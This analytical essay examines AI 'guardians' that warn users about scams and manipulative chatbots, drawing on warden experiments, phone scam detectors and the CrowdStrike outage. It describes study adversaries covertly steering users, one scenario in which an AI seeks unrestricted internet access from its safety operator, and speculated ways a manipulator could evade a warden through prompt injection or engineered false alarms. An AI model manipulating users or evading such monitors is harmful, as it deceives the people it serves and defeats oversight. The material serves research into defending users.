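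Some of Ruth's weaknesses would not carry over to the model. She may read Daniel's message on a crowded bus with the Friday deadline in mind, but the model can read every message with the same care and look up the company each time. Gwern thinks many of the flaws in current models' work come from too little computation, and a guardian could use far more computation to check a message than Ruth would use thought, so the copy should make fewer hasty mistakes. But if Ruth believes the message because she trusts Daniel about money, a model that has learned to trust him as she does has the same reason to believe it. The slow campaigns that worried Wei Dai would exploit beliefs and loyalties of this kind.

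Suppose one scam in ten fools Ruth and one in ten gets past her guardian. If the two fail independently, only one scam in a hundred gets past both. If half the scams that fool Ruth also fool the guardian, one in twenty gets past both. If the same scams fool both, the figure is one in ten, and the guardian gives her no added protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

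Asking Ruth does not solve the problem. The guardian should ask her when its copies disagree, but copies trained on the same person's history may all make the same mistake, and then it doesn't ask. If it does ask whether Daniel's message is genuine, Ruth says yes, and the guardian trains on her wrong answer, which makes it easier for the next thief to impersonate Daniel.

A model of Ruth could be more useful for predicting her reactions than for judging messages. It could make the predictions that Christiano's guardian relies on, and a separate model that did not share her trust in Daniel could check the facts. But the thief could use the same method. Gwern thinks the main differences between people's personalities and moral values take very little information to describe. If so, the thief might build a rough copy of Ruth from her public posts and test his drafts on it. A commenter in a Hacker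 News thread about Gwern's essay asked whether someone could also train a model to replicate a successful scammer, and nothing in the technique prevents this.

### Watching the user instead of the message

Forethought's "guardian angel" relies less on imitation. As Forethought describes it, the system runs on top of its user's email, chat, documents and phone, and looks for signs that she is about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to her stated values. Some classifiers look for common kinds of mistake, such as financial or privacy risks, and others look for a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the system may do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give a detailed warning. Users can also let it alert someone they trust.

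This design could catch a perfectly convincing scam. Even if the guardian classified Daniel's message as genuine, it could detect that Ruth was about to send a large sum in a hurry to someone she had never paid before, and suggest waiting until morning. It would help less against a slow change in her opinions, because she might not do anything unusual at any one moment.

Forethought and Gwern also measure success differently. Gwern wants the model to match what its user would do, while Forethought wants people to endorse the outcome later. Forethought's standard gives a clearer answer for the bettor, provided she regrets her bets afterwards. It also gives the guardian a reason to resist what its user wants now, and Forethought acknowledges that people could find such a system paternalistic. Forethought presents the sketches as a rough research note, and thinks a guardian would have to be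 very reliable before users put up with it. It suggests starting with modest tools, such as an email plug-in that notices an angry message and offers a cooling-off period.

Forethought's warning about "fallen angels" applies to this design. A classifier that detects when Ruth is tired can be used to advise her to postpone a purchase, or to show a shop when to make its offer. The option to alert a trusted person could protect her from a thief, but a controlling partner could use it to supervise her. Forethought would keep the data on the user's device where possible. This makes the data harder for outsiders to exploit but doesn't protect the user from someone who controls the device or its software.

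### Scam detectors in phones

The guardians already in use are narrower, looking only for fraud and not for other kinds of persuasion. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Scam Detection for phone calls, in which a Gemini model on the phone checks the conversation for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call. The phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it elsewhere. Users have to switch the feature on, and it never runs on calls with their contacts. Google gives the example of an IT professional in California who stayed on the line with a caller who posed as his bank and knew his name and address. When a warning appeared, he hung up and checked his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. The warning led him to a source the caller did not control, as good advice should. But Google chose this success story to present its own product, so it cannot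 show how often this happens.

PhoneArena reported that an earlier update to Google's Messages app also used a model on the phone to warn about suspected scam texts or move them to the spam folder. Ruth can still open that folder, so wrongly moving a message there does less harm than deleting it.

In October 2026 Google announced an optional mode called Enhanced protection, and Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, found it reaching users later that month. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, explains that the mode uses Gemini models in the cloud to assess conversations with unknown senders. The models run in an encrypted environment called Private AI Compute, which Google says even it cannot look into. This resembles the sealed hosting that Gwern wants, although here one company supplies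 the model, the server and the phone's operating system. Geewax and de Andrés (2026), in *On-Device AI Against Scams*, describe a project by Google DeepMind and the Singapore government's technology agency that instead runs small Gemma models on the phone to catch scams in private chats, without sending any data to the cloud.

Android also blocks some things outright, mostly by exact rules. If a caller claims to represent a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is calling, and hangs up if it is not. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reports that since December the phone has also stopped users from enabling Developer options, a menu of advanced settings, during a call with an unknown contact. Android now also blanks out login fields and payment screens in Chrome while a user is sharing their screen.

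| Protection | What it examines | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for calls | Speech in suspicious calls, never those with contacts | Phone | Warns |
| Scam Detection in Messages | Text messages | Phone | Warns or moves to spam |
| Enhanced protection, conversations | Chats with unknown senders | Google's cloud | Warns |
| Enhanced protection, links | Unfamiliar links, using live web data | Phone | Warns |
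| Verified financial calls | Whether the bank placed the call | Phone and bank's app | Ends the call |
| Developer options lock | Whether the user is on a call with an unknown contact | Phone | Blocks the setting |

The checks in the last two rows come closest to what Anderson's panel wanted, because engineers can specify exactly what each check should do and test whether it does. They resemble Ruth's rule about confirming requests for money by telephone. The language models cover many more kinds of scam, but nobody can specify their correct behaviour as exactly.

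The thief who has taken over Daniel's account would get past several of these protections because Daniel is one of Ruth's contacts. Enhanced protection would not send the conversation to the cloud, and Scam Detection would not monitor a call from Daniel's number. Exempting contacts spares Ruth's friends from surveillance and false alarms, but it makes a stolen account more useful to a thief. The link check might still catch the nine-day-old website.

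### How accurate the detectors are

Google says its defences protect users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. The figure counts every call or message that Android blocked or flagged as possible spam or a possible scam, including any false positives. Judging the detectors' accuracy would require knowing what share of scams they catch and how often they flag harmless calls and messages.

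Most of the other published figures compare phones. Google (2025) surveyed 5,100 people in the United States, Brazil and India with the polling company YouGov. As Android Authority noted, iPhone users were 65 per cent more likely than Android users to report three or more scam texts in a week. But people can report only the scams they recognise, and scammers may not target both groups equally. Android Authority also cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found AI-based protections in nine areas on Android and two on the iPhone, but a phone with more protections does not necessarily catch more scams.

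Google commissioned Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which examined four phones over a month. Google reports that its own Pixel 10 Pro came first for default protection. In *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, Lee and Farafonova (2026) still claim that Android has the highest level of built-in scam protection, citing a newer Leviathan evaluation.

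Omdia's *Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (2026), which Google distributes, gave the Pixel 10 Pro 75 per cent for protection against scams and phishing, the Samsung Galaxy S25 50 per cent and the iPhone 17 Pro Max 25 per cent. These percentages are marks on a scale, not the share of scams each phone stopped. Every phone tested missed some phishing attempts.

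## The warden experiments: a second AI that warns the user

Phone makers have published little about how often a scam warning prevents a bad decision or discourages a good one. Researchers began to measure both in 2026. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an advisory guardian that they call a warden. The warden more than halved the success rate of an AI trying to manipulate people, but it also discouraged some people from following good advice from honest AIs.

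### How the warden works

The warden is a language model that reads a conversation between a user and another AI. After each message from the other AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a note that the other AI cannot see, and then the user replies. The warden cannot see the other AI's private reasoning. It also cannot block the other AI's messages, so the user still makes every decision.

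Wachowiak and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as the warden and gave it a page of instructions, which amount to a rough working definition of manipulation. The warden should step in when it sees false urgency, guilt, impersonated authority, suspicious claims, attempts to bypass established procedures, or pressure that grows after the user resists. It should stay silent when a request looks routine, when the user is coping well, or when its concerns are speculative. Each note gives a risk level and a warning of two or three sentences, including one concrete thing to do.

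The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions while chatting with an AI. The AI was an adversary with a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout, and the rest had none. The adversary ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Results with human participants

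Participants made the adversary's target decision 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. Some might have chosen the worse option without any persuasion, but that applies equally to both groups.

| Decision | Adversary's hidden goal | Fall in adversary's success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 points | Some users became too cautious |
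| Which folders a coding assistant may open | The user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users offered narrower access |
| Which plan to present to a board | A bold plan likely to pay less | 38 points | More users chose the better plan |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Some users rejected sound advice |

The hiring result could be due to chance. Each scenario had only about 60 conversations with an adversary, split between people with and without a warden, which is too few to establish a difference of 19 points. But there is also reason to expect a warden to do worse at hiring. A user can calculate a fund's expected return and can see that a simple website does not need access to every personal file, but comparing two job candidates takes judgment, so the warden has fewer clear flaws to point out. This fits the earlier conclusion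 about Christiano's parity argument, that a guardian does best when an attack has a checkable flaw.

Participants who had a warden afterwards rated it on a five-point scale: 3.9 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and predictable, and 3.8 for reliability and competence, although most had little experience of similar systems. They gave these ratings before the researchers explained the study, so they did not yet know which AIs had been adversaries. The ratings show that people are willing to trust a warden after a few conversations, but whether it deserves that trust depends on how often its warnings are right.

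The researchers also tested whether the adversary did better when it knew something about its target. In one of each participant's two adversarial conversations, it received the participant's scores on a short personality test and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This made no significant difference. The estimates ranged from 18.8 points worse in the hiring scenario to 20.1 points better in the board pitch, so the study was probably too small to detect a moderate effect. A thief who had read years of Ruth's posts would also know far more about her than he could learn from a short questionnaire.

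### What happens when the other AI is honest

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. The warden did the most damage in the hiring and investment scenarios. In hiring, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one conversation, it described an honest consultant's doubts about the user's preferred candidate as an attempt to overturn the user's decision. In the investment scenario, honest brokers recommended the fund with the best expected return. The warden presented this as possible manipulation and reinforced some users' existing wish to avoid the worst case.

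The warden's downside was less clear in the other two scenarios. Users with a warden were less willing to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder it needed, but they usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the text instead, so the assistant could still do its job with a little more work for the user. In the board pitch, the warden's notes moved people towards the better plan even when the AI was honest.

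The warden therefore helped least against adversaries in the hiring scenario, which is also one of the two where it did the most harm to honest advice. Both problems probably have the same cause. Honest and dishonest consultants can both raise doubts about a candidate, and a warden that reads only the conversation may be unable to tell which doubts are sincere.

### Simulated conversations

Wachowiak and colleagues also released a benchmark, COAX-Bench, in which language models play every part. Its 14 scenarios include the four above. In one of the others, a senior doctor presses a hospital to treat a board member's spouse first, and in another, an AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. The researchers ran 16,212 simulated conversations. The main experiment used seven model families, including Claude, GPT and Llama. Within each family, the strongest model played the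 adversary and the weakest played the person it was trying to persuade.

The adversary succeeded in 34.7 per cent of these conversations without a warden and 12.3 per cent with one. The success rate of honest agents fell by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

The warden's strength made little difference. The adversary succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time with a weak warden, 12.8 per cent with a medium-strength one, and 10.8 per cent with a strong one that was as capable as the adversary. Only the difference between the weak and strong wardens was statistically significant. Christiano had assumed that a guardian would need to be about as capable as the attacker, but these results suggest that a much weaker one can provide most of the benefit, at least against an adversary that is not trying to evade it.

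The weak warden was the same model as the simulated user. The adversary persuaded the user about a third of the time when it had no warden, but most of those attempts failed when a second copy of the model watched the conversation and sent notes. If the two copies had always made the same mistakes, the warden would have made no difference. So a guardian built on an easily fooled model can still help, provided its job is different from the user's. This is mildly encouraging for Gwern's proposal, although his guardian would share its user's beliefs and loyalties as well as her weaknesses.

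Changing the user's instructions may provide much of this benefit without a second model. In another experiment, the researchers dropped the warden and told the simulated user to look out for urgency, flattery, guilt and claims of authority, to ask for evidence, and to delay if unsure. This sceptical prompt performed competitively, though several wardens did better. It adds no model to the trusted computing base, so it is a simpler alternative for software agents, but people do not follow written instructions as consistently as models do.

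The content of the notes also mattered. When the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, the adversary's success rate was 23 points higher than when the warden could explain what was wrong and suggest a response. The researchers have not yet repeated this comparison with people, so they do not know how much human participants were responding to the warden's reasons and how much to the alarm itself.

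The simulations are generally better for comparing wardens than for predicting what people will do. Simulated users followed the warden's advice against adversaries much more closely than human participants did, and no single model was a good stand-in for a person.

### When a warden does more good than harm

Half the conversations in the human study involved an adversary. The proportion is presumably much lower in ordinary life, which changes the balance between the warden's benefits and harms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. The warden lowers the manipulator's success rate by 35 points, so it prevents 17 or 18 bad decisions (50 × 0.35 = 17.5). It also lowers the rate of good decisions in the other 950 conversations by 8.6 points, so it prevents about 82 good decisions (950 × 0.086 = 81.7).

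| Manipulative conversations per 1,000 | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 85 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 82 |
| 200 | 70 | 69 |
| 500 | 175 | 43 |

If a manipulated decision and a spoiled one are equally costly, the warden is worth having only when more than about 20 per cent of conversations are manipulative. But falling for a scam is usually worse than missing a good offer. Let *b* be the fall in the manipulator's success rate, *c* the fall in good decisions with honest AIs, and *k* the number of times worse a manipulated decision is than a spoiled one. The warden breaks even when the manipulative share of conversations is

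c / (c + k × b)

With *b* = 35.0, *c* = 8.6 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 19.7 per cent. If a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful (*k* = 10), it falls to 2.4 per cent. With the simulated figures of 22.3 and 14.8 points, the two thresholds rise to about 40 per cent and 6 per cent.

The value of *k* depends on the decision. Ruth loses a possible gain if her guardian talks her out of an honest investment tip from Daniel, but she might lose her savings if it lets a thief's tip through. In the hiring scenario *k* is close to 1, because both kinds of mistake end with the weaker candidate getting the job. The warden in these experiments is therefore easier to justify for money transfers than for everyday advice.

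These thresholds are rough. The 8.6-point loss comes from about 240 conversations with honest AIs, so sampling error alone could be 8 to 10 points in either direction. With equal stakes, the threshold would be about 5 per cent if the true loss were 2 points and about 31 per cent if it were 16 points.

A designer can improve the balance by running the guardian only where manipulation is more common. Google does something like this by checking calls from strangers but not from contacts. A designer could also show only the most serious warnings. In the simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about adversaries as about honest agents, but they sent medium-risk notes more often about honest agents. Hiding the medium-risk notes might therefore prevent many false positives with little loss of protection, though this would need testing with people.

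### Labelling each manipulative message

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative messages and explains how they work. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. In every conversation, the chatbot secretly tried to move the person towards a harmful view, such as favouring risky financial decisions. Of the participants, 238 saw the labels and 250 did not.

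After the chatbot's third reply, people in the labelled group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden motive it might serve. A summary showed how many replies had used such tactics so far. The researchers had first tried a detailed panel that stayed open beside the conversation, but people in a pilot study found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

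Participants rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful view, while those with labels moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. The labels also lowered people's belief that the chatbot had good intentions, from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but had less effect on whether people planned to follow its advice.

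Many people in the labelled group kept engaging with the chatbot as if nothing were wrong. The researchers classified all 1,927 of this group's messages and found no resistance in 40.5 per cent of them. People argued with what the chatbot said in 28.4 per cent and challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent. People who resisted less also tended to move further towards the harmful view, but they may simply have been easier to persuade.

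The 40.5 per cent figure probably overstates how often people ignored the labels. It includes messages they sent before the first notice appeared, and everyone had to send at least seven messages, so nobody could respond to a warning by leaving at once. Smith and colleagues still worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about a manipulative chatbot but also reassures them that it is safe to keep talking to it. Someone in Ruth's position would often do best to end the conversation with a thief and telephone Daniel.

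The study's main weakness is the source of its labels. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and hidden motive it would use, and the interface took its labels from this plan. Ruth's guardian will not see the thief's plan. The researchers had tried to label replies from the text alone, but when two of them independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs little more than expected by chance. The 78 per cent reduction therefore shows what labels can do when they come from a reliable source. The study also did not test an honest chatbot, so it cannot show how much harm mistaken labels would do.

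### A detector that makes mistakes

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a detector that used only the text of the chat. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot's script included ten "dark patterns", manipulative behaviours such as flattering the user, favouring a brand, or claiming human memories. In some groups, when the detector found one, an animated dog beside the chat barked and asked the user to think again.

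People who got a warning they could dismiss followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for people with no protection. In one test the chatbot promoted a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half the unprotected group chose it, but only 13 per cent of those who got dismissible warnings did.

Other versions worked less well. When people had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0 per cent of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from having no protection. When they were instead briefed about dark patterns before the conversation, roughly the human equivalent of the sceptical prompt, they followed about 60 per cent, and the difference from no protection was not quite significant. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

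The detector's labels matched the script on 92 per cent of messages when the researchers were choosing a model, but on only about 80 per cent during the experiment. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted dark patterns and raised 4.1 alarms about the other 18 messages. Nearly a third of its alarms were about messages meant to be harmless, and most of these were probably false positives, because human reviewers found dark patterns in only 2 per cent of a sample of such messages. The warnings still reduced manipulation overall, but the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, and people using an honest chatbot would have got only the false alarms.

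The warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the scripted dark patterns, and people with warnings were no more likely to do so. Afterwards, they reported no greater awareness of manipulation than the unprotected group. Someone who changes their mind because of a warning, but cannot say what was wrong with the message, depends on the monitor being right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, which a company with other aims could use to steer people. They recommend independent audits of the monitor and running it on the user's own device.

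### Adversaries that know about the guardian

The instructions that Wachowiak and colleagues published for their adversary tell it to persuade the other party and do not mention a warden, so the adversary in these experiments was not trying to get past one. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a warden with human users against an adversary built to defeat it.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on hiding manipulation from people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, most with a chatbot's help. One book in five was secretly sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When they also told it to conceal what it was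 doing, the figure fell to 40.7 per cent.

Concealment thus removed about half of the chatbot's influence above chance. It also made the promotion harder to spot: people's average accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. A guardian might likewise force manipulators to be subtler and therefore less persuasive, even when it fails to catch them. But this chatbot was hiding its promotion from shoppers, who rarely noticed anything. Hiding it from a model that checks every message might reduce the chatbot's influence by a larger or smaller amount.

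Salvi and colleagues also tried telling people openly that the chatbot would promote some books, and put a "Sponsored" label on each one. This lowered the figure only to 55.5 per cent, which was not a significant change. The effect was weaker than the warden's, but the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others and people had little reason to avoid them. A "Sponsored" label also gives a buyer much less information than a note explaining why a particular fund is a bad choice.

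An adversary that knew about the warden could present its case as a balanced discussion of pros and cons, which the warden in the hiring scenario already had trouble telling apart from honest advice. It could also try prompt injection, since the warden has to read the adversary's messages.

A dishonest broker might even exploit the warden's suspicion. In the investment scenario, the warden's notes sometimes drove people away from the best fund because an honest broker had recommended it. To steer a user away from that fund, a dishonest broker could recommend it in an exaggerated, pushy way and wait for the warden to warn against it. The user would then reject the good option on the advice of an assistant she trusts. Nobody has shown that this works, but in the experiments the warden sometimes objected to good advice, and users acted on its objections.

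### Using a guardian for months

Each of these studies took place in a single session. People who see many warnings tend to stop noticing them, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that this happens more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance. False positives would probably make the problem worse, as false alarms did in Christiano's story. Other users might come to rely on the guardian completely. No experiment with a warden has run long enough to show which is more common.

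Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer, though with a different kind of assistant. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fabricated, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 points on the items they discussed. This was close to a best case because the researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong.

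People's accuracy on the new items, which they judged without help, was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. The whole decline came from failing to recognise fabricated news. But accuracy on items judged at the start of each session, before people used the AI, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that some of the larger decline came from tiredness or a temporary dependence on the AI that wore off between sessions. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much accuracy would have changed without it.

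If a guardian weakened its user's judgment in this way, its benefits would be harder to measure. The warden study compared people who had a warden with people who had never had one. After Ruth had used a guardian for a year, a study would need to compare how well she does with it to how well she copes when it is offline or misses something. In those cases, she might by then do worse than if she had never used it.

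## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. No attacker was involved. The security software itself contained a mistake, and it ran in the operating system's kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. If millions of people relied on one company's guardian, a faulty update could affect all of them in the same way.

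### Why the product ran in the kernel

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to detect and stop attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. When an ordinary application has a serious error, Windows closes it and the user can reopen it, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

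Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. Software in the kernel can watch the whole system, including every program that starts and every file that changes, and block an action before it happens. It can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. Even attackers with administrator rights find it hard to switch off, and it may be faster at jobs such as inspecting heavy network traffic.

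These advantages correspond to two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, that it run on every access and resist tampering. The third was that it be small enough to verify. Besides watching and blocking, CrowdStrike's kernel driver interpreted new detection rules that the company sent out several times a day. Much as Nibaldi did in 1979, Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel and moving jobs such as reading new rules to user mode, where ordinary applications run and a failed program can restart.

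### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new type of rule, meant to catch attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Each rule had 21 fields, which the sensor was supposed to compare with 21 pieces of information about what had just happened on the computer. The code that gathered this information supplied only 20 pieces, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to this mismatch.

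The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had something other than a wildcard in that field. The next time Windows notified the driver of relevant activity, the driver looked for a 21st item in a list of 20. It found a meaningless number just past the end of the list, treated it as a memory address and tried to read from that address, which crashed Windows. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2024, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board.

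Several safeguards could have caught the mismatch, and CrowdStrike has since changed all of them:

| Safeguard | Why it missed the fault | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that builds the sensor | It did not compare the number of fields with the number of values supplied | It now makes this comparison |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now put a specific requirement in each field |
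| Stress test in March | It used a rule that matched any value | Engineers now test every new rule, not just the first of its type |
| Validator that checks rules before release | It assumed that the sensor would receive 21 values | It now has extra checks |
| Driver on the customer's computer | It did not check that the 21st value existed | It now checks before reading |
| Release process | Every customer received the rules at once | Rules now go out in stages |

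The validator passed the new rule because it checked the rule against the same faulty definition that had caused the problem. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company relied on the March test, its trust in the validator and the success of four earlier rules of this type. But none of those earlier rules used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the new one would work.

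CrowdStrike stresses that the update was configuration data, not code. The company had been releasing new sensor code in stages, but it had not done the same with data. In a trusted computing base, data that can crash the system need as much care as code that can. Guardians will depend on similar data, such as lists of known scams and written instructions to the model. A company could change how millions of guardians behave by editing one paragraph of those instructions.

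### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It reached only Windows computers that were online during that time and had a recent version of the sensor. The withdrawal came too late for many of them because the sensor had saved the faulty file to disk. When these computers restarted, the driver loaded early during startup, read the file and crashed them again. Some stayed online long enough to download the corrected file. For the rest, CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave instructions for repairing each computer by hand. A congressman from Mississippi pointed out at the hearing that a rural office might wait days for someone who could do this.

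CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of its level before the update, and this number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. The company had withdrawn the faulty update in little more than an hour, but customers needed up to ten days to recover.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. The damage was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

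Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the most widely quoted estimate of the outage's cost. It covers only direct losses to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them. Parametrix put the losses at $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in banking and $860 million for six airlines. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, and it published the estimate five days afterwards, while customers were still repairing computers. Delta Air Lines' chief executive later said the outage had cost his airline alone $500 million, so either Delta suffered far more than its competitors or the estimate for airlines was too low. If Parametrix is roughly right, the worldwide total must be higher than $5.4 billion, because its figure leaves out smaller companies, public services and almost everyone outside the United States.

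Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of this. Fortune (2024) reported that two other firms had estimated insured losses, with Guy Carpenter putting them at $300 million to $1 billion and CyberCube at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA also saw criminals use the outage in phishing messages. A guardian's failure would give them a similar opening, since a thief could write to Ruth offering to restore her protection while she had no working guardian to check the offer.

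### Speed and staged release

Before the outage, CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these content updates a day, each to all its customers in one session. It had good reason to hurry, because when it learns of a new attack from one customer, the others stay exposed until they receive the update that stops it. A guardian's maker would have the same reason. If a new scam imitating Ruth's bank appears in the morning and her guardian learns to recognise it the next day, the warning may come after she has paid.

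Fast release had also worked well for a long time. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had kept up this pace since it began using such updates, and that the validator had been in place for more than a decade. Ten years at 11 updates a day comes to about 40,000 updates, so one disaster is a low failure rate, but it reached every customer who was online.

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group first, watches for problems and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, the update might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other computers would have had to wait for the update, though, and some might have been attacked in the meantime.

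A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that an update is faulty and *F* the harm a faulty update does to each user. Let *a* be the chance that, during the delay, a waiting user falls victim to the attack the update would have stopped, and *A* the harm that attack does. If the first group reveals any fault before the update goes further, staging does less harm on average when

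p × F > a × A

The size of the first group doesn't affect this comparison, because each user outside it gains the same protection from faults and runs the same risk by waiting. If *p* is 1 in 40,000 and the two harms are equal, staging is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 40,000 waiting users would fall victim to the attack. On these assumptions, speed is often the better choice.

But the model treats each user's loss separately. If a hundred hospitals lose their computers on the same day, they cannot take one another's patients, so the harm is greater than if they had failed on different days. That makes *F* larger for a simultaneous failure and strengthens the case for staging. The value of *a* also differs between updates. The update that caused the outage was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, so delaying it a few hours would probably have exposed very few customers.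 A company could reserve instant release for updates that counter attacks already under way, although engineers have the least time to test those.

CrowdStrike now treats content updates as it treats code. It tests them on its own computers, then sends them to customers who have volunteered to be early adopters, and then makes them generally available. Customers can wait longer or refuse an update, and Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. He acknowledged that those who wait go without the latest information about threats. A company can update a few test machines early and its critical systems later, but Ruth has only one guardian, so she would depend on other people to try updates first.

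Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty Symantec update had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, moving code out of the kernel and building a way to restore computers automatically to a working state. But safe deployment was still an unsolved problem in September 2024, according to SecurityWeek's report on a meeting between Microsoft and security vendors. Vendors have to decide which machines to update first when customers' systems differ so much, and how to pause or reverse an update that has begun to spread. They also have to protect the update channel, since anyone who hijacked it could reach every customer.

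### McAfee and the vital Windows file

Unlike CrowdStrike's driver, which crashed before it could classify anything, McAfee's antivirus software ran as designed in 2010 but misidentified a legitimate Windows file as malicious. On 21 April, McAfee released a set of virus descriptions numbered 5958. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, the software then began to identify svchost.exe as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Many other programs use this file. Microsoft (2010) warned customers that once McAfee's software had quarantined the file, making it inaccessible to Windows, the computer would restart repeatedly.

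It was reasonable to watch the file because, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted at the time, malware often injects itself into svchost. Ruth's guardian is in a similar position because Daniel's account is genuine but a thief may be using it.

Many McAfee customers used a program called ePolicy Orchestrator to update all their computers from one place. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that the program seemed to have spread the bad file faster, and that it could not deliver the correction because the affected computers lost their network connections. The incident was much smaller than CrowdStrike's. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gives early estimates that start at 30,000 computers.

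The software matched a file against a description and acted on the match. The description was wrong, but the software could not have detected that itself, so better error handling would not have prevented this. McAfee noticed quickly only because Windows cannot run without that file. If the software had quarantined a rarely used file instead, the mistake might have continued for months.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

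Microsoft began work on an alternative to kernel drivers two months after the CrowdStrike outage. With the new Windows endpoint security platform, Windows collects information in the kernel and passes it to security products running in user mode. The products determine what to block, and Windows blocks it. If a product crashes, the rest of the computer should keep working.

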